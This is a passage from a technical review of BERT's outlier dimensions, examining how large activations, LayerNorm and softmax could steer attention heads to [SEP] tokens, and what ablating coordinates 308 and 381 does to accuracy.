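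Bondarenko and colleagues then examined the attention heads they associated with these coordinates. In examples from head 3, nearly all the attention went to [SEP] and other tokens with little content, whose value vectors were small, so the head performed a no-op. In other examples, some attention went to ordinary words, so the head updated only some of the tokens. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) describes the same pattern in BERT-base, where much of the attention goes to common tokens with near-zero value vectors.

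These maps agree with the vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured, but the way Bondarenko and colleagues matched heads to coordinates is doubtful. They assigned coordinate 180 to head 3 because each head works on 64 consecutive features and head 3 covers features 128 to 191. The queries, keys and values are divided this way, but the hidden state is not. Every head computes its query and key from all 768 coordinates, so an outlier at coordinate 180 can affect any of the twelve heads in the next layer. Head 3 may well perform no-ops, but the matching feature range is no reason to think that coordinate 180 causes them.

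The counts also cover only layers 10 and 11, whose FFN outputs feed the attention in layers 11 and 12. Clark and colleagues found the heaviest attention to [SEP] in layers 6 to 10, so the outliers in these counts could not have affected it. The 2021 plots show outlier coordinates in the earlier layers, but without a count by token.

### How LayerNorm changes an outlier

An outlier in the FFN's output must pass through a LayerNorm before it can influence the next layer's attention. In *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that LayerNorm's learned scale amplifies outliers.

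Wei and colleagues emphasise the LayerNorm after attention, one of two in each BERT layer. In a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, they found that coordinate 308 of this LayerNorm had an unusually large scale and unusually large outputs. Some of the LayerNorm's outputs were as low as −60, while its biases lay between about 0 and 3.

Since no standardised value can exceed 27.7 in size, and a positive bias only pulls the output upwards, a coordinate can reach −60 only if its scale is at least

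$$\frac{60}{27.7} \approx 2.2$$

Wei and colleagues tested the effect on quantization by taking the scale out of the LayerNorm. They multiplied it into the weights of the next block and into the residual path, which leaves the network's full-precision output unchanged. They quantized the LayerNorm's output to 6 bits and compared it with the original using cosine similarity, where 100% means two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity fell as low as 93.31% in one layer with the scale in place, but was at least 98.70% in every layer without it.

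Weaker outliers remained after the scale was removed, so the scale amplifies the outliers but is not their source. Because the scale is the same for every token, it can't explain why [SEP] has larger outliers than other tokens.

The two teams also attribute the loss of accuracy to different parts of the layer. When Wei and colleagues quantized BERT to 6 bits, keeping the output of the LayerNorm after attention unquantized raised the MRPC score to 83.09, compared with 87.75 at full precision. Doing the same for the LayerNorm after the FFN left the score at 31.86. Bondarenko and colleagues had traced the problem to the residual sum after the FFN, but Wei and colleagues never quantized that sum, so their test could not have shown that it was a cause.

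### How far below the other tokens [SEP] lies

Wei and colleagues found that coordinates 308 and 381 of the LayerNorm output had extreme values for almost every token. The values were even more extreme for [SEP], and often for [CLS], full stops, commas, and common words such as "the", "and" and "of".

An extreme value can direct attention to [SEP] only if it differs between [SEP] and the other tokens. If it adds the same amount to every score in a row of the attention map, the softmax weights don't change.

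A clipping test by Wei and colleagues roughly shows the size of this difference. They clipped the outputs of the LayerNorms after attention at various limits in a full-precision BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, and recorded the accuracy.

| Lowest value allowed | QNLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91.84 |
| −60 | 91.67 |
| −45 | 91.25 |
| −40 | 90.28 |
| −35 | 85.54 |
| −20 | 72.52 |

In layers 3 to 8 (counting from zero), limits of −60 and −45 each affected 3.92% of tokens. In layers 5 and 6, a limit of −30 also affected 3.92%. So in those two layers, a small set of tokens has values below −60, and no other token has values below −30.

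These tokens are very probably the [SEP] separators. Each QNLI input has two, which would make up 3.92% of all tokens if the average input were 51 tokens long. Wei and colleagues don't say which tokens make up the 3.92%, but they name [SEP] as an example of a token with especially large outliers.

They conclude that the most extreme outliers matter little, because clipping them to −45 lowers accuracy by only 0.59 points. But the test doesn't show whether BERT would still attend to [SEP] if the difference between separators and other tokens were gone. In layers 5 and 6, a separator clipped to −45 still lies at least 15 below every other token, so its outlier is smaller but still present. Accuracy falls sharply only when the limit is −35, which also affects many ordinary tokens in the early layers, including 22.5% of all tokens in layer 0.

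### Why the lists of coordinates differ

Coordinates 180 and 720 stand out in activation counts, but *BERT Busters* identified 308 and 381 by searching LayerNorm parameters. The two methods measure different quantities at different places in the model.

| Source | What it measures | Where in the layer | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) | Scales and biases, with no input text | LayerNorm after the FFN | 308 and 381 |
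| Wei and colleagues (2022) | Size of activations | LayerNorm output | 308 and 381, given as examples |
| Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) | Number of activations beyond six standard deviations | FFN output, before the residual addition | Mostly 180 and 720, but also 123, 225, 308, 381 and 526 |

The lists overlap, since 308 and 381 are among the seven coordinates from 2023. Several differences between the methods could explain why the lists differ on which coordinates are most important.

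The LayerNorm after the FFN can turn a huge value into a modest one. Take coordinate 381 in layer 11, with its scale of 0.185 and bias of 1.234. If its standardised value were −20, LayerNorm would output

$$0.185 \times (-20) + 1.234 \approx -2.5$$

This shrinking appears to be common. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) reports that the FFN's output has outliers in a few specific coordinates, where the following LayerNorm tends to have small scales. The researchers also measured how much the FFN changes the way tokens draw on one another. When they ignored the 1% of coordinates (about eight) with the smallest scales, this effect fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT. These coordinates therefore account for over half of the FFN's effect by this measure, and LayerNorm then suppresses most of it.

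Wei and colleagues found that LayerNorm amplifies outliers, while this study found that it shrinks them, but Wei and colleagues mainly examined the other LayerNorm. The 2023 paper cites earlier work in which the outlying weights of BERT's two LayerNorms cancel each other out. If so, both findings can be correct, and whether a coordinate looks like an outlier depends on where in the layer it is measured.

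The counts also don't measure how far a coordinate exceeds the threshold. A coordinate that barely passes six standard deviations at every [SEP] gets a higher count than one that exceeds that threshold by a wide margin at half of them. The parameter test checks for extreme scales and biases across the whole network, while the counts come only from layers 10 and 11. Coordinates 180 and 720 could fail the parameter test because they become extreme only in the last few layers, or because their biases are ordinary.

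These explanations remove any contradiction, but finding out which one is right would require the LayerNorm scales and biases of coordinates 180 and 720, along with their activations before and after LayerNorm in the same layers. The question matters for judging the ablations because Kovaleva and colleagues disabled 308 and 381 but not 180 and 720, where most of the counted outliers lie.

### Outliers and attention at the same tokens

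The tokens with the largest outliers also receive a lot of attention. The hypothesis depends on this overlap, because outliers spread evenly over all tokens could not help a head single out [SEP]. But at least two other explanations would produce the same overlap.

Word frequency might cause both the outliers and the attention to separators. Wei and colleagues suspect that separators, full stops and commas have large outliers because they are common in the training data. They noticed that these tokens' word embeddings already have larger values than others before the first layer. Frequency probably isn't the full explanation, because Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no relation between how common a word is and how much attention it gets. Their finding also complicates the outlier hypothesis, since words like "the" and "of" often have larger outliers than rarer words, yet frequent words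 in general don't attract more attention. Evidently, an outlier isn't enough to draw attention to a token unless it is much larger than those at common words or lies in coordinates that the heads respond to.

The way separators behave could also cause the outliers, rather than the reverse. Clark and colleagues found that separators direct more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other, so their hidden states may depend very little on the surrounding text. The FFN would then receive nearly the same vector at [SEP] in every input, and training could easily lead it to produce the same extreme output each time.

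The size of the outliers varies widely between models trained for the same task. In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch with ordinary attention and found a largest activation of 735, averaged over the validation texts. Liao and Monz trained the same kind of model on the same two sources, books and Wikipedia, and measured 3,857, about five times as large. The two models predicted masked words about equally well, with perplexities of 4.49 and 4.71 (perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the right word, so lower is better).

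Liao and Monz also trained BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and its largest activation averaged only 151. Quantizing it to 8 bits raised its perplexity from 4.84 to 5.54, while BERT-base's rose from 4.71 to over 4,600. LayerNorm could explain part of this, since its output is nearly the same for a very large value as for an enormous one. But if BERT-large attends to [SEP] as heavily as BERT-base does, heads can concentrate their attention there with outliers about 25 times smaller than BERT-base's.

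## Theory: how a large activation can steer a head to [SEP]

Measurements show that outliers and heavy attention occur at the same tokens, but not that one causes the other. Algebra can show whether a large activation could steer a head to [SEP], and how large it would have to be. The mechanism that Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in 2023 starts in one layer and takes effect in the next:

1. The FFN outputs a very large value in some coordinate at [SEP].
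2. LayerNorm rescales the vector, but the coordinate still stands out.
3. The next layer's query and key matrices carry the large value into the key of [SEP].
4. A few large products dominate the score between each token and [SEP].
5. Softmax turns this high score into nearly all of the attention.
6. The value vector of [SEP] is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

They add a claim about training: because softmax never outputs an exact zero, the outliers keep growing for as long as training continues.

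The formulas for a BERT layer allow all six steps. They also allow a head to single out [SEP] without any outlier, so algebra alone can't confirm the hypothesis.

### The lead that softmax requires

The later steps determine what the earlier ones have to deliver, so it helps to start with softmax. Suppose one of $n$ tokens receives a share $p$ of the attention and the others divide the rest equally. Its score must then exceed theirs by

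$$\Delta = \ln\left(\frac{(n-1)\,p}{1-p}\right)$$

For a head to give [SEP] 99.9% of its attention in a 128-token sequence, the softmax input for [SEP] must exceed those for the other tokens by ln(127 × 999), or about 11.75. The head divides every dot product by 8 before the softmax, so the dot product for [SEP] must be about 94 higher than for the other tokens.

| Attention to [SEP] | Lead in score | Lead in dot product |
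|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.0 | 56 |
| 99% | 9.4 | 76 |
| 99.9% | 11.75 | 94 |
| 99.99% | 14.1 | 112 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Each tenfold cut in the attention left for other tokens requires [SEP]'s score to rise another 2.3 points above theirs. The lead would have to be infinite for their attention to be exactly zero, because the exponential of any finite score is positive. In practice, 32-bit arithmetic rounds a weight to zero once its score is about 104 points below the highest.

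Bondarenko and colleagues write that a no-op needs exact zeros, but a head can come close enough without them. In one head, Kobayashi and colleagues measured vectors with lengths from 0.96 to 12.66. Suppose [SEP] has the shortest vector and every other token has the longest. With 99% of the attention on [SEP], it contributes a vector of length 0.95, and all the other tokens together contribute at most 0.13. Raising the share to 99.9% cuts the other tokens' contribution to at most 0.013, but [SEP] still contributes 0.96. Most of what the head adds comes from [SEP], and shifting more attention to [SEP] can't reduce that contribution.

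### What LayerNorm lets through

BERT's attention reads hidden states that have just come out of a LayerNorm, where no standardised value can exceed 27.7. This ceiling follows from the fact that a token's 768 standardised values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so they sum to 0 and their squares sum to 768. Let one of them be $m$. The other 767 then sum to $-m$, and their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, at $-m/767$ each. This gives

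$$m^2 + \frac{m^2}{767} \le 768 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m^2 \le 767 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |m| \le 27.7$$

Several outliers in the same vector have to share this allowance. If seven coordinates are equally large and have the same sign, none of them can exceed $\sqrt{761/7}$, or about 10.4.

To see how large the raw value must be, suppose the other 767 coordinates average zero and the outlier is $r$ times their standard deviation. LayerNorm turns it into

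$$m = \frac{r\sqrt{767}}{\sqrt{768 + r^2}}$$

| Raw outlier, as a multiple of the others' spread | Standardised outlier | Standardised spread of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 20.3 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 26.7 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 27.7 | 0.03 |

Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the FFN output has to be very large because LayerNorm normalises it. This is right up to a point, but a raw value 100 times the spread of the others already reaches 96% of the ceiling, and making it ten times larger adds only one more unit after normalisation. The need for a high score therefore can't explain why a raw outlier would grow far beyond 100 times the spread.

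Further growth also makes the other coordinates so small that the hidden state of [SEP] is nearly identical in every text, as the last column shows. Its key and value vectors then hardly vary either. Training would only have to make one fixed value vector small, which is easier than shrinking a different vector in every text. This may be part of why very large outliers are useful, but the six steps don't depend on it.

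The second step is less certain because the learned scale in the LayerNorm before the next layer's attention tends to shrink the FFN's outliers. In the BERT layers where the FFN most affects how tokens draw on each other, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* reports a correlation of −0.45 to −0.78 between a coordinate's scale and the average size of the FFN's output at that coordinate. A scale of 0.185, like that of coordinate 381 in layer 11, shrinks an outlier at the ceiling from 27.7 to 5.1.

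A large value at [SEP] can also come from the LayerNorm after attention, where Wei and colleagues found the amplified outliers, and reach the end of the layer through the residual path, bypassing the FFN. The same analysis of feed-forward blocks found that in most layers the vector on the residual path is more than twice as long as the FFN's output, although the gap is smaller in layers 10 and 11. The FFN is therefore a plausible source of the outlier in late layers but may not be the main source in earlier ones.

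### From hidden state to score

The formula for attention usually leaves out the biases, but BERT's queries and keys have them. For one head, with $x_i$ as a row of 768 numbers,

$$q_i = x_i W^Q + b^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K + b^K$$

Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i W^Q (W^K)^\top x_j^\top + b^Q (W^K)^\top x_j^\top + x_i W^Q (b^K)^\top + b^Q (b^K)^\top$$

Neither term with the key bias $b^K$ depends on $j$, the token that receives the attention. Together they add the same amount $c_i$ to every score in a row of the attention map, and softmax removes it:

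$$\frac{e^{s_{ij} + c_i}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il} + c_i}} = \frac{e^{c_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c_i}\sum_l e^{s_{il}}} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

*Multi-Head Attention* (Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi, 2020) pointed out that the key bias is redundant in BERT and similar models, and *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) confirmed this in experiments.

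The query bias $b^Q$ does matter, because its product with the key depends on $j$ but not on $i$. This product raises or lowers a token's score by the same amount for every query. If it is large for [SEP], every token attends more to [SEP], which is the vertical pattern.

The query bias contributes $\sum_c u_c x_{jc}$ to the dot product, where $u = b^Q (W^K)^\top$ is a list of 768 weights. An outlier at coordinate $c$ has a strong influence if $u_c$ is also large. Suppose [SEP] differs from the other tokens only at coordinate $c$, by 27.7. For [SEP] to lead by 94, $u_c$ must be 94/27.7, or about 3.4. If a small LayerNorm scale has cut the difference to 5.1, $u_c$ must be about 18.

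Suppose instead that [SEP] has no outlier, but differs from the other tokens by 1 in each of the 768 coordinates, higher in half and lower in the rest. A weight of size 0.12 on each coordinate, with signs that match these differences, produces the same lead of 94. The vector $u$ has length 3.4 in both cases, so the weights are no larger overall.

An outlier is one way for a head to single out [SEP], but not the only way. LayerNorm gives every standardised vector the same length, $\sqrt{768}$, so an outlier only turns the vector towards one coordinate axis. A key matrix can project onto any other direction just as well. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) draws the related conclusion that without LayerNorm, some keys lie in the region enclosed by the others, so no query can give them the highest score. Scaling all the vectors to the same length removes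 this problem.

Training may still favour single coordinates because LayerNorm and Adam, BERT's optimiser, don't treat all directions alike, whereas a key matrix does. LayerNorm has a separate scale and bias for each coordinate, and Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. This argument is about what training tends to find, so the score formula alone can't show whether it is correct.

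### Outliers can also act through the queries

Even without a query bias, BERT's queries would have something in common. The hidden state that enters attention is $x_i = \gamma \odot z_i + \beta$, where $z_i$ is the standardised vector, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are LayerNorm's scales and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Substituting this into the query gives

$$q_i = (\gamma \odot z_i)\,W^Q + \left(\beta W^Q + b^Q\right)$$

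The second bracket is the same for all tokens, so LayerNorm's bias acts as an additional query bias. Outlier dimensions have unusually large biases by definition. Coordinate 381 in layer 11, for example, has a large bias and a small scale, so its value is nearly the same at most tokens. Such a coordinate adds almost the same vector to each of their queries. If the key of [SEP] is large in that direction, the outlier dimension could produce a vertical pattern even if its value at [SEP] were unremarkable.

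Two studies of other networks show that trained models do use score terms shared by all queries. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) studied a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which produces text from left to right and attends heavily to the first token. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of 300 inputs gave to the first token, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

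| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the key weights for the three coordinates with massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The weights that correspond to $u_c$ were also largest at the coordinates with massive activations. This is good evidence that large activations can direct attention through the query bias in a real model, though about 65% of the attention remains when the keys are computed without those three coordinates. GPT-2 also differs from BERT in that its sink depends on the position of the first token. Replacing that position's vector with the next position's cuts the attention to 0.017. Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that every component of this mechanism is dispensable elsewhere, because other architectures lack query biases and still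 have attention sinks.

The other study, *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026), concerns vision transformers, which, like BERT, let every token attend to every other. The researchers added a learned number for each token to the scores in its column. This number is the token's hidden state multiplied by a list of weights, so it has the same form as the query-bias term. After further training, it came close to the average score in the token's column, increasingly so in deeper layers. The networks kept most of their accuracy when the researchers used this number to choose which columns to keep and removed the others, up to 90% of them in the last layer. Attention without a left-to-right order can therefore have a large component that is the same for every query. The experiment doesn't show whether outliers produce this component.

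### What a small value vector leaves unchanged

Once [SEP] has nearly all the attention, the head outputs roughly the value vector of [SEP]. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this vector is short, which suggests that the head adds little to the hidden state. Their measurement supports this step of the theory better than any other step. The biases and LayerNorm also affect the result, so the hidden state doesn't simply stay the same.

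Values have a bias too, $v_j = x_j W^V + b^V$. The attention weights add up to 1, so the head always adds the whole of $b^V$, whichever tokens it attends to:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W^V + b^V$$

For the head to output nothing, $x_j W^V$ at [SEP] must cancel $b^V$. An outlier makes this easier because it keeps the hidden state of [SEP] nearly constant, so $x_j W^V$ is also nearly constant and can cancel the fixed $b^V$. Namazifar and colleagues found that the value bias matters more to a model than the query bias does.

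BERT also applies LayerNorm after the residual addition. Even if all twelve heads output zero, the result is $\text{LayerNorm}(x_i)$, which generally differs from $x_i$ because this LayerNorm standardises the vector again and applies its own scales and biases. In a pre-norm network, the same zero output would leave $x_i$ unchanged. A no-op in BERT therefore means that a token receives no information from other tokens, though its coordinates may still change.

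### Does training keep enlarging the outliers?

Bondarenko and colleagues conclude that training will always produce a gradient that enlarges the outliers, because the derivative of softmax is never exactly zero. But whether the outliers grow also depends on the gradient's size and direction.

Let [SEP] have a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ in one row of the attention map, with $\varepsilon$ left for all the other tokens. Write $g_{\text{SEP}}$ for the rate at which the error $L$ changes with the weight on [SEP], and $\bar g$ for the corresponding weighted average over the other tokens. The gradient for the score of [SEP] is then

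$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{\text{SEP}}} = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(g_{\text{SEP}} - \bar g)$$

Training lowers the score of [SEP] if attending to the other tokens would reduce the error, and raises it only if attending to them would increase the error. Even then, the gradient shrinks along with $\varepsilon$, the share of attention on the other tokens. The factor $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is 0.09 when [SEP] gets 90% of the attention and about 0.001 when it gets 99.9%.

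If training changed the lead directly, at a rate proportional to this gradient, the lead would keep growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would take ten times as long as going from 99% to 99.9%.

LayerNorm further weakens the gradient that reaches the raw outlier, because a standardised outlier near its maximum barely responds to changes in the raw value. Compared with when the raw outlier is 10 times the spread of the other coordinates, the response is about 44 times weaker at 100 times the spread and about 39,000 times weaker at 1,000 times.

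Adam complicates this because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. A tiny gradient can therefore still cause a full-sized step if it keeps the same sign and no larger gradients affect the same parameter. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT with weight decay, which pulls weights back towards zero. Continued growth is possible, but a non-zero derivative doesn't guarantee it. A simple check would be to record the outliers at intervals during training, and retraining with a modified softmax is a stronger one.

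### Evidence from BERT's own heads

The appendix to the 2021 paper examines these steps inside BERT most directly. Bondarenko and colleagues displayed the 64 products, one per head dimension, that add up to each query-key dot product in the sixth head of layer 11 for the first text in MNLI's development set. Most tokens attended to [SEP] because of only a few of these products. The researchers were cautious, writing that this "suggests" a link with the outliers in the residual connections and that they "hypothesize" that outliers merely help to produce a useful attention pattern.

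This result calls for caution, partly because it covers only one head and one text. In addition, each of the 64 numbers in a head's key is a weighted sum of all 768 coordinates of the hidden state, so a large one may come from a single outlier or from hundreds of ordinary values.

The pattern also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Cordonnier and colleagues point out that rotating a head's queries and keys by the same matrix leaves all its attention scores unchanged. A suitable rotation could therefore spread the few dominant products over all 64 dimensions without changing how the head behaves.

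Splitting the score by hidden-state coordinate avoids both problems. For query $i$, coordinate $c$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{8}\,\left(x_{\text{SEP},c} - x_{l,c}\right)\left(W^K q_i^\top\right)_c$$

to the lead of [SEP] over another token $l$. The 768 contributions add up to the full lead, and rotating the head's axes doesn't change them. If the seven outlier coordinates supplied most of the lead across many heads and texts, that would be strong evidence for the third and fourth steps. If they supplied little of it, heads would have to be finding [SEP] in some other way.

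The 2023 paper's link between coordinate 180 and head 3 also depends on how the heads are numbered, which is arbitrary. If we swapped heads 3 and 9, moving their query, key and value weights and the matching parts of the output projection, the layer's output would stay the same. But the paper's rule would then link coordinate 180 to a different set of weights.

Heads in BERT-base also use much of the same information from their input. Cordonnier and colleagues combined the query and key matrices of the heads in each layer and found that about a third of the dimensions captured almost all of the variation in their product, so an outlier coordinate could easily influence several heads at once. Bondarenko and colleagues found similar no-op patterns in several heads, and report that the heads with these patterns vary with the random starting weights.

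### A proof that some tasks require a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that any softmax model that performs a certain task must have an attention sink.

The task resembles what head 8-10 does for direct objects, in that the model must act on a particular kind of token and otherwise do nothing. Every input begins with a start token and contains one trigger token at a random later position. Three coordinates of each token's vector mark whether it is the start token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The other coordinates, of which there are at least two, are random, except in the start token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not the start token. At every other position, it must output zero.

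The main theorem concerns a single softmax attention layer with one head. As the model's worst error approaches zero, every position except the trigger must, with high probability, give almost all of its attention to the start token. More precisely, for any small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that, in every model whose worst error is at most $\eta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every position except the trigger gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention to the start token.

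The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that away from the trigger, some ordinary token keeps a fixed share of the attention, however small the model's error becomes.
2. The output there must be close to zero, so this token's value vector must be close to zero as well.
3. The same holds for a whole range of possible tokens, including two that differ by a fixed amount in just one content coordinate.
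4. Place each of these two tokens before a trigger. The correct averages differ by a fixed amount, but both tokens now have value vectors near zero, so the model has almost no information with which to tell them apart.
5. The attention to the trigger's own value vector could still vary, but this changes the output along one direction only. With at least two content coordinates, the proof can pick one whose difference isn't confined to that direction, so the model must make an error it was assumed not to make.

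The ordinary value vectors therefore can't be small, because the head's output at the trigger depends on them. At other tokens, the head's attention has to go somewhere harmless instead. This argument depends on softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to 1. Ran-Milo also constructs a head that uses ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights add up to 1. That head solves the task perfectly and gives no attention to the start token.

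For models with several layers, the guarantee is much weaker. At least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found a head that gave the start token almost no attention, while other heads had strong sinks.

The theorem doesn't cover BERT, because each token in Ran-Milo's model attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, while even the first token in BERT attends to the whole input. The proof relies on this restriction. The first token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its value vector has to be tiny. The proof also moves tokens into much shorter sequences, which is possible because later tokens can't affect earlier outputs. An extension to other attention functions keeps the same restriction.

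A version for bidirectional encoders seems likely, though. With $V$ for the head's combined value and output matrices, its output at token $i$ is exactly zero only if

$$\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, V x_j = 0$$

Each term involves token $i$ and one other token. If we replace the content of one of those other tokens and keep the rest fixed, its term must stay the same, or the sum would no longer be zero. The value vectors of all possible contents would therefore have to lie along a single line, and the head could not output averages of content that varies in two or more dimensions. So a bidirectional head with finite scores can't solve the task exactly either. It can get close by attending almost entirely to a token with a small, constant value vector. Showing that every near-perfect solution must do this would require a separate proof.

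Ran-Milo's mathematical model also leaves out LayerNorm, biases, the FFN and the residual path, all of which give BERT more ways to reach the same result. The theorem describes models whose worst-case error approaches zero, but BERT's no-ops only have to be good enough for its training tasks.

Even if Ran-Milo's result covered BERT, it would only support the claim that heads need somewhere to put unwanted attention, not that they need outliers. The start token in Ran-Milo's task is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and in the experiments all the random content lies between −1 and 1. At positions other than the trigger, the trained one-layer model still puts nearly all its attention on the start token. No input coordinate is larger than 1, so the start token's entire lead in attention score must come from the query and key matrices.

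## Ablations: what breaks when outlier dimensions are removed

The algebra doesn't settle whether BERT's heads rely on a few very large coordinates to attend to [SEP]. Two groups have tested this more directly by removing those coordinates from a trained model. Accuracy collapses, and the vertical attention patterns disappear. But the ablation also disrupts much else in the model, so the loss of attention to [SEP] may not be what causes the drop in accuracy.

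### Zeroing 48 parameters

In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva and colleagues removed an outlier dimension by setting its scale and bias to zero in the LayerNorm that follows the FFN in every layer. The coordinate then equals zero for every token. BERT-base has 12 layers, so removing one dimension changes 24 parameters, and removing both 308 and 381 changes 48 of the model's 110 million.

Disabling the outlier dimensions raised BERT's loss on its original task, predicting masked words, from 2.30 to 4.53 on Wikipedia text. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct word, so the increase is as if the typical probability had fallen from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 93. Disabling two random dimensions instead gave an average loss of 2.31 over 1,000 draws. The other models tested were vulnerable too.

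| Model | Coordinates removed | Loss, intact | Loss without random coordinates | Loss without outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

Guessing evenly among RoBERTa's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the ablation removes about two thirds of RoBERTa's advantage over guessing. The damage also affects unmasked words. In one example, BERT without its outlier dimensions turned "the river babbling" into "the child babble".

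Kovaleva and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE tasks and zeroed the two coordinates without further training. The MNLI score fell by 27.9 points and the STS-B score by 44.1. Zeroing random pairs of coordinates changed no score by more than 1.1 points on average. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task and found the same effect. Their averages include CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

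| Task | Intact | Without two random coordinates | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 58.4 |
| QNLI | 91.4 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| SST-2 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 90.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| CoLA | 56.9 | 56.4 | 47.3 | 33.8 | 15.9 |
| STS-B | 89.0 | 88.9 | 56.9 | 78.1 | 35.7 |

The MNLI result is fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across runs, but the standard deviation for STS-B is 15.3, so the size of that drop is uncertain. The damaged model still does much better on MNLI than the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

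Removing both coordinates lowers BERT's score by more than the sum of the separate losses. On MNLI, the score drops 3.1 points without coordinate 308, 11.3 without 381, and 26.1 without both. Each coordinate may partly compensate for the absence of the other, or errors may compound from layer to layer.

When Puccetti and colleagues removed RoBERTa's two outlier dimensions, 77 and 588, its MNLI score fell from 87.6 to 44.9. Most of that loss came from 588 alone. They also changed the definition slightly, requiring an outlier dimension to have extreme parameters and also be at least five times as damaging to MNLI accuracy when removed. This definition guarantees that removing outlier dimensions hurts accuracy, but the comparison with random coordinates is still informative.

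### Size, depth and recovery

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether disabling any equally large parameters would damage the model as much. They disabled the 24 largest scales across all of BERT-base's output LayerNorms, together with the matching biases, and the loss rose only to 2.74. Disabling the 24 largest biases and the matching scales raised it to 3.42, still well below the 4.53 from disabling the outlier dimensions. They concluded that the outlier dimensions matter both because of their size and because they are extreme at the same position throughout the model.

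Both comparisons probably removed parts of the outlier dimensions themselves, because the sets overlap. Coordinate 308 has the largest bias in layers 1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 12, and 381 has the largest in layers 9 and 11, so the 24 largest biases in the model almost certainly include several of these. Coordinate 308 also has the largest scale in layers 8 to 11. A better control would have excluded 308 and 381.

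Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled each coordinate on its own. The loss averaged over all the non-outliers was again 2.31. These non-outliers included coordinates 180 and 720, where Bondarenko and colleagues counted most of the extreme activations in layers 10 and 11. We can't tell from this average whether those two matter, because if removing either of them raised the loss by a full point, the average over 766 coordinates would rise by less than 0.003.

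Zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 in only the first layer, or only the last, had little effect. Zeroing them in the last layer and progressively more of the earlier ones made the loss steadily worse. The last layer's output goes straight to the part of the network that predicts words, without passing through another attention head. Most of the damage must therefore arise when later layers process the altered vectors.

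Puccetti and colleagues removed outlier dimensions from one layer at a time to separate the effect of a layer's depth from the effect of how many layers were changed. Removing dimension 381 did the most harm in layers 4 to 6. Removing dimension 308 harmed masked-word prediction most in layers 10 and 11.

Fine-tuning can repair nearly all of this damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed both coordinates before fine-tuning rather than after, BERT scored 1.4 points below the intact model on MNLI and 1.6 below on STS-B. The largest loss was 2.9 points, on CoLA.

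On STS-B, fine-tuning could hardly have regrown the missing parameters, so the other weights must have adapted. With roughly 6,000 training pairs, four passes in batches of 64 take fewer than 400 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00005, Adam could move a parameter by only about 0.02 in total, whereas the bias of coordinate 308 reaches 1.3 in magnitude.

So the information needed for STS-B was not stored only in dimensions 308 and 381. BERT depends on these dimensions largely because the rest of its weights were trained with them in place. But the recovery doesn't prove that BERT can do without them for language modelling, because GLUE is a lenient test. Kovaleva and colleagues point out that even a BERT with random weights can learn the GLUE tasks fairly well.

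### The vertical patterns disappear

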